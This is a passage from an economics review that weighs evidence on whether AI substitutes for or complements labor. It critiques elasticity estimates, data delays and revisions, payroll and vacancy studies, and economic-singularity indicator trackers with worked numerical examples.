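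The estimates may also depend on their starting values. The equation is nonlinear, so the computer starts from guesses and improves them step by step until the improvements become small. Katz and Jung started δ at 0.2 for every group of workers and ρ at −0.8. For the AI period, the estimates of δ ended between 0.16 and 0.25, and those of ρ between −0.71 and −0.78. They relaxed the stopping rule when the search had trouble converging, so some searches may have stopped close to where they began. Restarting from their own estimates gave nearly the same results, but this could also happen if the first search had stopped too early. A more convincing check would start from very different values, such as a δ of zero and a positive ρ.

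Their estimates of AI's effect on output are also hard to reconcile. The production function implies that AI raised GDP by 0.008% in the average country between late 2022 and mid-2025. In a separate test, they found that labor productivity was 2.5% to 5.7% higher in countries that had passed a certain number of chatbot visits per person than in countries that had not, which is at least 300 times the first estimate. The two figures cover different groups of countries, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

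### AI laboratories and the unit of AI

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, do have a price and a quantity. They wanted to know whether AI companies could speed up research by adding researchers (human or artificial) without adding computing power. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 observations in all, and estimated

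ln(computing power per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of computing power)

This gave a σ of 2.58, which makes computing power and researchers strong substitutes. They then argued that researchers may need experiments close to the size of the company's largest models, so the relevant input is the number of such experiments rather than raw computing power. This changed the estimate to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that researchers and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions.

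Both results come from the same shift in spending from wages to computing power. Suppose the price of computing power halves while the largest models come to need ten times as much of it. A large experiment then costs five times as much. If companies spend a growing share of their budgets on an input that is getting cheaper, as a unit of computing power is here, σ must be above 1. If the input is getting more expensive, as a large experiment is, σ must be below 1.

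The second estimate is based on weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures on research computing by company and year, so they assumed that research computing was always a third of the computing power used for training. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, so the regression can only measure how headcount varied with wages and model size. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed.

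Neither figure measures how easily AI replaces workers, because Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did no research before 2025. But an analyst running a cross-country regression must also choose a unit, and could count tokens (the pieces of text by which AI companies bill their customers), hours of chip time or completed tasks. The prices of these units need not move together, and this study shows that the choice of unit can determine whether σ is above or below 1.

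### Three cents for a dollar of labor

*Payrolls to Prompts* seems to offer the most direct evidence of substitution. Stevens, an economist at the expense-management company Ramp, used its records of firms' spending on freelance marketplaces, such as Upwork and Fiverr, and on OpenAI and Anthropic between 2021 and 2025. Firms that had relied most on freelancers cut their freelance spending more and raised their AI spending more than firms that had relied on them least. The most reliant firms spent $0.03 more on AI for every $1 less they spent on freelancers, while a middle group spent $0.30 more.

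This ratio is not an elasticity. A firm that spends $100,000 on freelancers might cut that by $10,000 and buy $300 of AI, or cut it by $90,000 and buy $2,700 of AI. Both cases give $0.03 of AI spending per dollar cut from freelancers, but the second replaces nine times as much labor. Calculating σ requires knowing how the mix of freelancers and AI responded to a given change in their relative price. The $0.03 is closer to the relative price itself, if the AI does the work the freelancers used to do.

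That condition may not hold. Some of the firms may have needed less freelance work after 2022 for reasons unrelated to AI, which would make AI look cheaper than it is. The firms that relied most on freelancers were spending unusually large amounts on them in late 2021, so part of the later drop could be a return to normal. The records also omit spending on AI from Google and Microsoft, and the cost of the engineers who set AI up. The headline figure is uncertain too, since the changes reported for the most exposed firms (a 0.8-point rise in AI's share of spending and a 15-point fall in the freelance share) give about $0.05.

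### If AI costs the same everywhere

Repeating Karabarbounis and Neiman's method for AI requires countries where the price of AI changed by different amounts. Such countries may be hard to find, and they acknowledge a version of this difficulty for machines. If countries could trade investment goods freely, a machine would have the same price everywhere, and its price relative to consumer goods and services would vary only because those cost different amounts in different countries. Tariffs and other barriers add some variation. AI services are delivered over the internet and face fewer such barriers, so a company in Kenya and one in Germany may well pay the same dollar price per token.

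When AI has the same price everywhere, the wage relative to the price of AI differs between countries only because wages differ. If AI does an hour of human work for $1, the relative price of labor is 50 where the hourly wage is $50 and 5 where it is $5. Regressing AI use on relative prices is then the same as regressing it on wages, which are closely tied to national income. The estimated σ therefore includes the effects of everything else that makes rich countries use more AI, such as better internet access or more office jobs.

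The problem would remain even if the analyst could control for all of that, because high wages partly reflect productive workers. In the production function from the first section, adding a term for workers' productivity gives

ln(AI per hour of work) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of AI) + (1 − σ) × ln(productivity of workers)

Suppose workers in a rich country are five times as productive as those in a poor one and earn five times as much, while AI costs the same and works equally well in both. The table shows how much more AI the rich country would use per hour of work.

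| σ | Effect of higher wages | Effect of more productive workers | AI per hour, rich country relative to poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 2.24 | × 2.24 | 5 |
| 1 | × 5 | × 1 | 5 |
| 2 | × 25 | × 0.2 | 5 |

The rich country uses five times as much AI in every row, so a regression on wages alone gives a slope of 1 whatever σ is. Estimating the elasticity for ordinary capital from wages alone has the same problem.

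Anthropic's slope of 0.69 between national income and Claude use is a valid estimate of σ only if higher pay has nothing to do with workers' productivity. If workers are 0.5% more productive for each 1% of extra pay, the same slope implies a σ of 0.38. If they are 0.8% more productive, it implies a negative σ, which is impossible. Claude use also includes private conversations and free accounts, which have no price, and this makes the slope even harder to interpret.

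Following countries over time does not solve this problem. If the world price of AI halves, it halves in every country, so year fixed effects remove the change. Only differences between countries in wage growth remain, and AI may itself be causing some of those. Dropping the year effects would let the analyst use the fall in price, but the estimate would then include the effects of everything else that changed in the same years.

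### Where else price differences might come from

An analyst therefore needs something that changes the relative price of AI and labor without changing workers' productivity. Exchange rates are one candidate. If a currency loses 20% of its value against the dollar, AI priced in dollars becomes 25% more expensive in local money, while wages adjust slowly. If firms then use 10% less AI per hour of work, σ is a little under 0.5. But a falling currency often accompanies a recession, and it also raises the price of imported computers. Comparing firms that pay for AI in dollars with firms in the same country that pay a fixed local price would remove much of this confounding.

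Payroll taxes are another source of variation in the price of labor relative to AI. A tax that raises the cost of labor by 5% makes AI relatively cheaper without making anyone more productive. If AI use per hour of work then rises by 4%, σ is about 0.8. The comparison fails if the government changed the tax because of what was happening to jobs, and firms may take several years to respond fully.

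Prices also differ between AI models, but people send complex work to the most capable versions, so price, quality and the type of work change together. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) used weekly data on model versions to estimate how the number of tokens per request responds to price. With two of its sets of instruments, a 1% higher price went with about 0.1% fewer tokens. With all four instruments, it went with 0.19% more, but a statistical test rejected that set. Among coding agents, tokens per request rose from 41,000 in March 2026 to 118,000 in October as the quality-adjusted price fell. Even a reliable estimate of the response to price would measure only the amount of AI that developers use for a given amount of output. Estimating σ would also require data on the hours people worked.

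## How late the statistics arrive, and which data come sooner

Statistics on output, jobs and pay are published late, so a regression run in December 2026 mostly reflects what AI had done to work by 2024 or 2025. Firms need time to reorganize around AI before it affects their workers, and statistical agencies then need time to record the effect and revise the published figures. These three delays distort cross-country comparisons in different ways, and faster private data shorten only the recording delay.

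### From adoption to effect

When a firm adopts a technology that changes how it works, productivity often seems to fall before it rises. In 2021 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern the productivity J-curve. Staff spend months redesigning procedures and retraining colleagues. That effort is an investment, but national accounts mostly don't count it as output, so the firm appears to produce less with the same people. Later the new procedures raise sales, and the firm appears to produce more without having invested more.

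In the invented firm below, 100 workers earn $6 million a year in total. For two years, ten of them stop serving customers and rebuild the firm's procedures around AI.

| | Before | While reorganizing | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured output | $10 million | $9 million | $11.5 million |
| Output per worker | $100,000 | $90,000 | $115,000 |
| Labor share | 60% | 66.7% | 52.2% |

An analyst who studied this firm during the reorganization would conclude that AI lowers productivity and raises the labor share, which makes it a complement by the labor-share test. An analyst who studied it two years later would conclude the opposite. In a cross-country regression, AI may look unproductive because the fastest adopters are still reorganizing, with temporarily low productivity, while slower ones have not started. The analyst can detect this error if the estimate switches between positive and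 negative when the sample ends in a different year. Letting the effect of AI vary with the years since adoption is better than assuming it is constant.

The United States may still be near the start of the J-curve. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review by Federal Reserve staff, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI's effects on the labor market have been small and mixed, and that most firms use it lightly or not at all. They attribute most of the recent rise in productivity growth to factors that predate generative AI, and they expect most of the transition to lie ahead. These findings are consistent with both a J-curve and a technology that has little effect, so the review doesn't establish which to expect.

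An upturn might appear first in the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centers. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that output per worker there grew by 13.70% between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, compared with 2.17% in the whole economy. That is about 6 points above the sector's average growth of 7.68% a year since 2010. The sector employs 1.8% of workers, but its output per worker is about four times the national average, so it produces roughly 7% of output. Six extra points of growth there would therefore add about 0.4 points to national productivity growth.

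That would be a lot from one small sector, but it is weak evidence on whether AI complements or substitutes for labor. Output per worker rises when firms sell more and also when they employ fewer people. The sector also includes the data centers that run AI, so some of the growth may come from producing AI rather than using it.

### From effect to record

The main US count of jobs comes from a monthly survey of almost 120,000 businesses and government bodies. A more complete count, the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, uses unemployment-insurance filings, which cover nearly every employee, but takes longer to compile. Berger (2026) noted in *The Preliminary Benchmark Revision Estimate* on August 27 that the survey ran to July 2026 but the census only to December 2025.

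The delay is longer for comparisons of many countries. The study of 133 countries that Paul and colleagues released in May 2026 uses unemployment data ending in 2024. Many of those countries do not run a labor force survey every year. The International Labour Organization (ILO) publishes modeled estimates for 189 countries, using economic growth and similar variables to fill the gaps. The number of countries with imputed figures changes from year to year and tends to be highest in the most recent years, which matter most for AI. The ILO warns that imputed figures are not based on national data and advises against using them to compare or rank countries.

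Suppose that in 100 countries unemployment rose by 1 point for each standard deviation of AI exposure, and other factors moved it 3 points above or below that. If only 60 of those countries ran a survey, the model fills in a change unrelated to AI for the other 40.

| | 60 surveyed countries | All 100 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated slope | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Standard error | 0.39 | 0.24 |

The imputed countries shrink the estimate by 40% and make it look more precise, because modeled values lack the scatter of real ones. Imputation can also create a false link. If the model assigns lower unemployment to countries with fast growth, and exposed countries grew faster, the imputed unemployment figures will be lower in exposed countries even if no survey found this. Researchers can check for these problems by counting the imputed figures for each year and rerunning the regression on the surveyed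 countries alone. If the slope changes a lot, the full-sample estimate partly reflected the ILO's model.

### From record to final figure

Once a year the US Bureau of Labor Statistics corrects its monthly jobs survey to match the fuller count. In *Jobs Revisions Show Small Loss, Manufacturing Among Big Losers*, Baker (2026) reports that these benchmark revisions removed 598,000 jobs from the year to March 2024 and 898,000 from the year to March 2025. The preliminary revision for the year to March 2026, which the Bureau published on August 28, would remove only 79,000.

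The 2025 revision of 898,000 jobs averages about 75,000 a month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Payroll employment rose 162,000 in August 2026* (2026) gave the first figure for that month, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026) put September's gain at 29,000. If these figures were too high by the same monthly amount, August's gain would be about half what was reported, and September would show a loss of 46,000 jobs.

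Specialists find these revisions hard to predict. The day before the August release, Berger thought the revision was more likely to be positive than negative. The preliminary revision can also change before it becomes final. For the year to March 2024, it was a cut of 818,000 jobs, about 220,000 more than the final cut. *So Much for the Manufacturing Employment Renaissance* (Econbrowser, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects the latest preliminary revision to shrink too. The Bureau will publish the final figure in February 2027. Because the Bureau corrects the March level each year, the figure for September 2026 should not get its own correction until February 2028.

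The revisions matter because they can be at least as large as AI's expected effects on jobs. In the modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI raises US unemployment by 0.1 points by 2030, or roughly 170,000 people. The 2025 revision was five times that number. Revisions also change comparisons between countries. Suppose AI use is 10 points lower in another country than in the US. Cutting US job growth by 0.6 points, about the size of the 2025 revision, then lowers the estimated slope between the two countries by 0.06 points of job growth for each point of AI use, although nothing about AI has changed.

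The labor share can also change when statisticians redefine income. In July 2013 the US Bureau of Economic Analysis began to count spending on research and development as investment instead of a running cost. This added roughly 2.5% to measured GDP, and the extra income counted as capital income. If workers had received $60 of every $100, they now received $60 of every $102.50, and the labor share fell from 60% to 58.5% without a change in anyone's pay. The Bureau revised earlier years too, so the US series has no sudden break. But European Union countries made the same change in September 2014, and an analyst who compared revised US figures with unrevised European ones would find a gap caused purely by accounting. Under the international accounting standard that countries agreed in 2025, data will also count as an asset, which should raise measured capital income most in countries whose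 firms collect a lot of it.

When running a regression, an analyst should save a copy of every data series and rerun it on later versions, because an estimate that holds in only one version can't yet support a conclusion. For US data, the St. Louis Fed's ALFRED archive keeps the figures as they stood on past dates.

### How far the evidence had reached by December 2026

The table shows where the data behind the main evidence stopped.

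| Statistic | Data run to | Countries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, ILO series used by Paul and colleagues | 2024 | 133 | partly imputed |
| Workers' AI use, survey used by Henseke | 2024 | 35 | small samples |
| Employment at Danish firms that use AI | late 2025 | 1 | adopters differ from other firms |
| Executives' reports of AI use and job cuts | January 2026 | 4 | opinions, not records |
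| Job postings and employment records, Chandar and Klein Teeselink | March 2026 | 41 | adoption inferred from job advertisements |
| US jobs, unemployment-insurance count | March 2026 | 1 | no occupations or AI use |
| US labor share, read from the capital share | assessed in May 2026 | 1 | changes with accounting rules |
| US jobs and base pay by age and occupation, payroll records | June 2026 | 1 | one payroll company's clients |
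| US output per worker | June 2026 | 1 | doesn't separate AI's role |
| US recent graduates' unemployment | August 2026 | 1 | few people surveyed |
| US jobs, monthly survey | September 2026 | 1 | benchmark due in 2028 |

The most recent rows cover only the United States. The row that covers the most countries ends in 2024, when most firms had barely begun to use AI, so cross-country comparisons of AI's effect on labor have to use the oldest data.

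### Payroll records

Payroll records are the fastest source that covers both age and occupation, because payroll companies know who works where each month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use records from ADP, which handles pay for one in six US workers. They follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, and sort occupations into five groups by AI exposure.

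Overall, the difference is small. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. The large gap is among workers aged 22 to 25, whose employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by 10% in the other three. The 19% shortfall comes from comparing the exposed groups' actual level, 0.89 times where they started, with the 1.10 they would have reached if they had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The same calculation gives 15% for July 2025.

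The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) turns this work into a public dashboard, updated monthly, that follows 25,000 firms with 4.6 million employees. In the data to April 2026, employment in the most exposed occupations had grown by 1.1% a year since November 2022, compared with 2.0% in the least exposed. Among the youngest workers, it had fallen by 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations and grown by 2.0% in the least exposed. This age group made up only 7.4% of the sample, so even a steep fall in its employment has little effect on the total.

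The dashboard also sorts occupations by how people use Claude. Young workers' employment fell or grew more slowly in occupations where more of the use was automating, but it had no clear relationship with augmenting use. In a regression that includes both kinds of use, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that one standard deviation more automating use went with a 9.8-point larger fall in employment for workers aged 22 to 25, a 3.6-point larger fall for those aged 26 to 30, and no significant difference for older groups. Augmenting use went with 2.4 points more growth among workers aged 41 to 49.

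This is some of the best evidence that substitution and complementarity occur at the same time. But the labels describe conversations, so they have the weakness described earlier, and the occupations that delegate most to Claude, such as programming, differ from others in many ways. The pay data don't settle the question, because base salaries grew at similar rates in exposed and unexposed work. That could mean AI has little effect on what workers are worth, or only that employers adjust salaries slowly. The data also leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in exposed jobs.

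The ADP records also have weaknesses that a national survey would not. ADP's clients are larger than the average employer, and job titles are missing for about 30% of workers. From 2022 to 2024, the most exposed young workers fell behind the least exposed by 13.2 points in the ADP sample but by only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey whose estimate is compatible with no gap. The two estimates are close in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ in education, health and public administration, where exposed young workers pulled ahead by 24.5 points in the survey. Part of the difference may come from the Census Bureau's new method for counting immigrants, which changed the survey's weights for 2024.

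Results from a fast source can also be revised without a schedule. Earlier versions of the Stanford study led with a regression that removed shocks to individual firms, which estimated a fall of 13% and later 16%. The later version leads with the simpler comparison because it requires no modeling choices. The researchers also changed how they fill in missing occupation codes and link the codes to AI exposure scores, which affected the regression results more than the raw ones.

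### Vacancies and the dispute over interest rates

Firms stop advertising before their staff numbers fall, so vacancies should move first. *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) uses 238 million US job advertisements collected by the data company Lightcast. Advertisements in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates and more than half a year before ChatGPT's release. Iscenko and Curto Millet conclude that higher rates, not AI, explain most of the fall in young workers' jobs. Both are economists at Google, which has an interest in the answer.

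Several arguments cast doubt on whether generative AI caused the decline in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers. Almost half of the decline had happened by June 2023. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to other companies' software only in March 2023 and released a business version in August 2023, so few firms could have replaced staff by then. About 38% of workers in the most exposed occupations are in information, finance and professional services, which react strongly to interest rates, compared with under 2% of workers in the least exposed occupations. Advertisements for exposed jobs also fell further than those for other jobs in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the reason.

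A hiring freeze can look like a fall in demand for entry-level work even when employers treat every age alike, because it reduces the youngest group most. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and firms neither hire nor dismiss anyone for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. Its oldest members move into the next group and no new 22-year-olds replace them, while older groups gain workers from the group below.

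The Stanford researchers answered in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). Using a published measure of how strongly each occupation reacts to interest rates, they found that occupations exposed to AI react less than others on average. Construction, for instance, is sensitive to rates but barely exposed to AI. Young workers in exposed occupations lost ground whether or not those occupations were sensitive to rates. In the researchers' August paper, controlling for rate sensitivity changed the estimated gap from 17.9 points to 17.8.

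The researchers themselves acknowledge a weakness in this reply. The measure comes from interest-rate changes before 2020 that mainly affected goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected software companies that had been growing on cheap money. They also concede part of the argument about timing. After they control for everything that affects a whole firm in a given month, the fall in exposed young workers' employment becomes significant only in 2024, and they accept that other factors caused at least some of the earlier decline.

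Swedish data complicate both positions. ProMarket published an analysis of every advertisement on Platsbanken, the public employment service's vacancy site. Advertisements began to fall in April 2022, right after the Swedish central bank first raised interest rates. They fell about 12% further in highly exposed occupations than in others, and the researchers found no additional decline after ChatGPT's release that they could distinguish from zero. This supports Iscenko and Curto Millet on timing. But the analysis also found no correlation between an occupation's AI exposure and its sensitivity to interest rates, which undermines their explanation for the timing. An overshoot in office hiring after the pandemic could explain both findings.

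The later widening of the gap is harder to explain with interest rates alone. The gap grew from 15% to 19% between July 2025 and June 2026, even though rates had stabilized and then fallen. The end of a pandemic hiring boom does not fit the pattern either. By Stanford's estimates for young workers, exposed occupations had gained about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020 and lost that gain by late 2022. They have since fallen about 17 points below where they started.

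Education is a more serious rival explanation. When the Stanford researchers control for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap shrinks from 18 points to 9 and is only weakly significant. Pandemic schooling may have left recent graduates less prepared, which would hurt them in exposed jobs regardless of AI. But AI may also be good at what degrees teach, and the control would then remove part of AI's effect. It seems fair to attribute little of the fall before 2024 to AI, and some unknown part of the fall since then.

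### Unemployment, surveys and nowcasts

A nowcast estimates the present state of the economy before official figures are available. Anthropic's framework for doing this combines data on which tasks a language model could speed up, which ones people use Claude for at work, and how much of that use is automated. It gives full weight to automated use and half weight to augmenting use. The results differ greatly from exposure scores. In computing and mathematical occupations, AI could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but Claude's use covers only 33%.

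The framework then compares unemployment among the quarter of US workers with the highest scores and the 30% who score zero, using the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. The gap has barely changed since ChatGPT's release. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic economist Peter McCrory updated the comparison in July and again found no relative rise in unemployment among exposed workers.

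Anthropic estimates that the method would detect a difference in unemployment of about 1 percentage point between exposed workers and others. A rise of that size in the exposed quarter of the workforce would add 0.25 points to national unemployment. If AI raised the national rate by 0.1 points and every lost job came from the exposed quarter, unemployment there would rise by 0.4 points, too little for the method to detect. The method would detect a severe white-collar recession in which the exposed group's rate doubled from 3% to 6%, but because it measures only the difference between groups, it would miss a rise that was equal across all occupations.

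It did find a sign of slower hiring. The share of people aged 22 to 25 who started a job in a highly exposed occupation in a given month was 14% lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, though the difference was barely statistically significant. The survey records no occupation for people who have never had a job, so it does not count a graduate who never gets a first job as an unemployed programmer.

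Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, an analysis from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that since late 2022, unemployment has risen more in occupations that are more exposed to AI's capabilities, especially among young workers. These workers were taking longer to find new jobs, not losing jobs faster. Even a small drop in the rate of job finding can raise unemployment. If 1.5% of workers lose their jobs each month and 30% of the unemployed find one, unemployment settles near 4.8%. If only 25% find one, it settles near 5.7% with the same rate of job loss.

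Anthropic and Kaymak disagree partly because Anthropic ranks occupations by actual use of Claude and Kaymak ranks them by what AI is capable of doing. The choice of AI measure therefore matters as much here as in a comparison of countries. The main test in Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026) compares recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees, so it doesn't require ranking occupations. They found no significant rise in recent graduates' relative unemployment through August 2026, even after counting people who want a job but have stopped looking. Because the test groups exposed and unexposed graduates together, gains for one could hide losses for the other.

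Data on unemployment benefit claims arrive sooner than survey data. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, by Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), presents a dashboard built from California's claims. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe its results as suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees. Claims track layoffs well but hiring freezes poorly, because people who never got a job usually can't claim. In *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (10/22)*, Berger (2026) follows claims along with ADP's job growth, postings on the job site Indeed and firms' headcount plans. These indicators quickly show changes in the labor market, but not whether AI caused them.

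The Budget Lab at Yale studies whether the mix of occupations is changing unusually fast. If AI were restructuring the economy, workers should be moving out of some occupations and into others. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), the lab's October 14 analysis found no clear link between AI use and employment. This is evidence against a large upheaval. But the occupational mix would change very little if a firm replaced two junior accountants with one senior accountant, and not at all if every occupation shrank by 5%.

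### Which of these exist outside the United States

Vacancy data cover the most countries. Lightcast collects advertisements in more than 160, and Chandar and Klein Teeselink combined postings with employment records in 41 of them. Public employment services such as Sweden's can supply complete national records. Denmark has administrative data on nearly every worker and firm, which arrive later than payroll records but are more complete. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same decline among young exposed workers there as in the United States, but it was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. Something other than AI may therefore be causing the decline, although workers can use chatbots without encouragement.

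No country other than the US seems to have a public monitor of payrolls by age and AI exposure like Stanford's. The data agreement keeps ADP's records private, so researchers can download only the results by occupation. ADP also removes the firms' identities, so researchers can't match the records to information on which firms use AI. Instead, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared US states by their use of Claude. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the states that use Claude most, and it fell least in the states that use it least. This is a small version of a cross-country comparison and has the same confounders, since the states that use Claude most also have many technology firms.

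Even where similar data exist, pooling them across countries can mislead. Suppose vacancies fall by 20% in two countries. In country A, a job website lists 80% of all vacancies throughout. In country B, employers are moving their advertising online, so the site's coverage rises from 40% to 60%. Postings on the site would then fall by 20% in country A but rise by 20% in country B.

| | Country A | Country B |
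|---|---|---|
| True vacancies, before and after | 100 → 80 | 100 → 80 |
| Share captured online | 80% → 80% | 40% → 60% |
| Advertisements recorded | 80 → 64 | 40 → 48 |
| Recorded change | −20% | +20% |

If online job ads cover a growing share of vacancies in country B but a constant share in country A, and country A uses more AI, the pooled data are biased toward showing that AI destroys vacancies. Country fixed effects don't correct this, because they remove only differences that stay constant over time. Comparing occupations exposed to AI with unexposed ones in the same country does correct it if coverage grew equally for both, but that is doubtful where ads for office jobs moved online before ads for manual jobs.

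Studies also measure exposure differently. The Swedish analysis uses its own index, while the US studies mostly use scores for American occupations. Each country has its own occupation codes, and converting between them moves some workers into different exposure groups. Interest rates also rose on different dates, so the same month can be before the increase in one country and after it in another.

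A safer procedure is to run the same design separately in each country, with the same age groups, exposure scores and start date, and to combine the estimates only if they agree. Suppose young workers in exposed occupations fall behind by 18 points in one country and by 2 in another, each with a standard error of 4. The average is 10 points, but the difference is 16 points with a standard error of 5.7, which puts it 2.8 standard errors from zero. The effect probably differs between the two countries, so the average is a poor estimate for either. The analyst should then look for the cause of the difference, starting with how the data were collected.

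## Building an early warning from economy-wide indicators

Payroll records and vacancies may change first, but they cover only particular workers in a few countries. If AI transformed an economy, its output, interest rates and division of income would change too, so economists have looked for early warnings in those statistics. Nordhaus (2021) gives the best-known list in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, where a singularity means growth that speeds up without limit because machines produce more machines.

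Nordhaus's model has two inputs: labor, which stays constant, and information capital, whose productivity grows by 10% a year. If σ between them is above 1, information capital earns a growing share of income. The economy can also produce more of that capital, so growth accelerates. With σ at 1.25, growth explodes after about 70 years. Nordhaus defines a singularity as growth of 20% a year, which the model reaches once capital earns about 80% of income.

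Wage growth also accelerates, reaching 200% a year by year 80, while labor's share of income tends to zero. In that economy, AI complements labor by the wage test but substitutes for it by the labor-share test. Nordhaus's tests check for runaway growth and a vanishing labor share, so they could all come out positive without anyone's pay falling.

| Statistic | Sign of a singularity | Result with data to about 2015 |
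|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labor | above 1 | ambiguous, close to 1 |
| Productivity growth | accelerating | negative, 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 |
| Capital's share of income | rising | positive, up about 0.5 points a year since 2000 |
| Capital relative to output | rising ever faster | negative, falling slowly |
| Information capital's share of all capital | rising | positive |
| Productivity growth that official figures miss | large and growing | negative |

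Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. If the trends of those years had continued, capital's share would reach 80% around 2100, and information capital would take even longer to dominate. This linear extrapolation is a weak method because the theory predicts acceleration.

### How Stanford's tracker rates the evidence

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) presents a Transformation Tracker of 12 US indicators, which the lab updates monthly. The tracker includes three of Nordhaus's tests (productivity growth, the capital share and information capital's share) but not the others.

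The lab drops σ because timely and consistent estimates are hard to maintain and interpret, as the disagreements over ordinary capital suggest. It drops productivity missing from official figures because nobody publishes a regular estimate. The capital-output ratio is a problem because it could move either way. Suppose an economy has $300 of capital for every $100 of output. If companies build data centers and capital reaches $330 when output is only $102, the ratio rises from 3.0 to 3.2. If automated production later yields $300 of output from $600 of capital, the ratio falls to 2.

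The rating works as follows.

1. The lab expresses each indicator so that a rise points toward transformation. It converts shares into logits, ln(s/(1−s)), which have no upper limit. An increase from 47% to 48% adds 0.04 to the logit, while one from 97% to 98% adds 0.42.
2. It fits a straight-line trend to data from (usually) 1997 to 2019, and allows departures from the line to persist for a while, as they do in real economies.
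3. It simulates alternative histories from that model and refits the model to each one, because the trend itself is uncertain.
4. It simulates values after 2019, centered on the trend's 2010 level. In effect, it assumes that the trend went flat in 2010.
5. It compares a one-year average of the real data with the simulated range. A value at or above the 95th percentile is strong evidence of transformation, and one between the 80th and 95th is mild. A value at or below the 20th contradicts transformation, and anything else is neutral.

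On July 1, 2026, the ratings were:

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong (2) | capital share of income; software and R&D as a share of private nonresidential fixed assets |
| Mild (4) | 10-year real interest rate; information equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral (6) | growth in output, labor productivity, total factor productivity and energy use; network-adjusted capital share in electronics, and its maximum across industries |
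| Contradictory (0) | none |

Total factor productivity is the output that growth in labor and capital does not explain. In May, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab counted two strong indicators, three mild and seven neutral. It saw no decisive evidence of transformation in May or in its later assessment.

The tracker deliberately uses direct measures of economic impact rather than more speculative leading indicators, so it is better at confirming a change than at predicting one. Its one-year average adds a delay. If growth jumped from 2% to 5% and the strong threshold were 4%, the average would take eight months to reach it, plus the time statisticians need to publish the data.

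### How often twelve indicators raise a false alarm

An indicator that hasn't changed will still rate as strong 5% of the time. If the 12 indicators were independent and none had changed, at least one would give a false alarm 46% of the time (1 − 0.95¹²). Exactly one would do so 34% of the time (12 × 0.05 × 0.95¹¹), and two or more would do so 12% of the time.

Repeating the check each year makes a false signal more likely. Over five independent yearly readings, there is a 95% chance of at least one false strong signal and a 47% chance that at least one year has two or more.

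By the same arithmetic, six of 12 independent indicators would rate as mild or strong only about 2% of the time if nothing had changed, so July's reading looks more striking than its two strong signals alone. But the indicators are not independent. Output growth and labor productivity growth use the same output figure, and electricity is part of energy use. If the 12 indicators were six pairs that always moved together, a false alarm would be less common, at 26%, but each one would involve two indicators, so the chance of two or more would rise from 12% to 26%. The chance of six mild or strong ratings would rise from 2% to 10%.

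The trend assumption matters more. Suppose a hypothetical indicator rises by 0.3 points a year from 1997 onward, with random deviations around that trend that have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. The threshold for a strong rating is 1.645 × 1.5, or about 2.5 points above the 2010 level. The trend crosses that threshold in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. By 2026 the trend is 4.8 points above the 2010 level, and the chance of a strong rating is 94%.

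| Indicators, with no real change | At least one strong | At least two strong |
|---|---|---|
| 12 independent | 46% | 12% |
| Six pairs that move together | 26% | 26% |
| 12 independent, two of them with the rising trend above | nearly 100% | 93% |

The last row may be the closest to the real tracker. In its notes, the lab describes both strong indicators, the capital share and the software and R&D share, as continuing their historical upward trends. The two may also share a cause, because software and R&D spending counts as investment and tends to raise the measured capital share as well as the software and R&D share.

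The lower the false-alarm rate, the more a strong signal should change an analyst's mind. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a transformation has begun, and that the indicator would certainly be strong if it had. A strong reading should raise that estimate to 69% if the false-alarm rate is 5%, but only to 11% if the rate is 94%.

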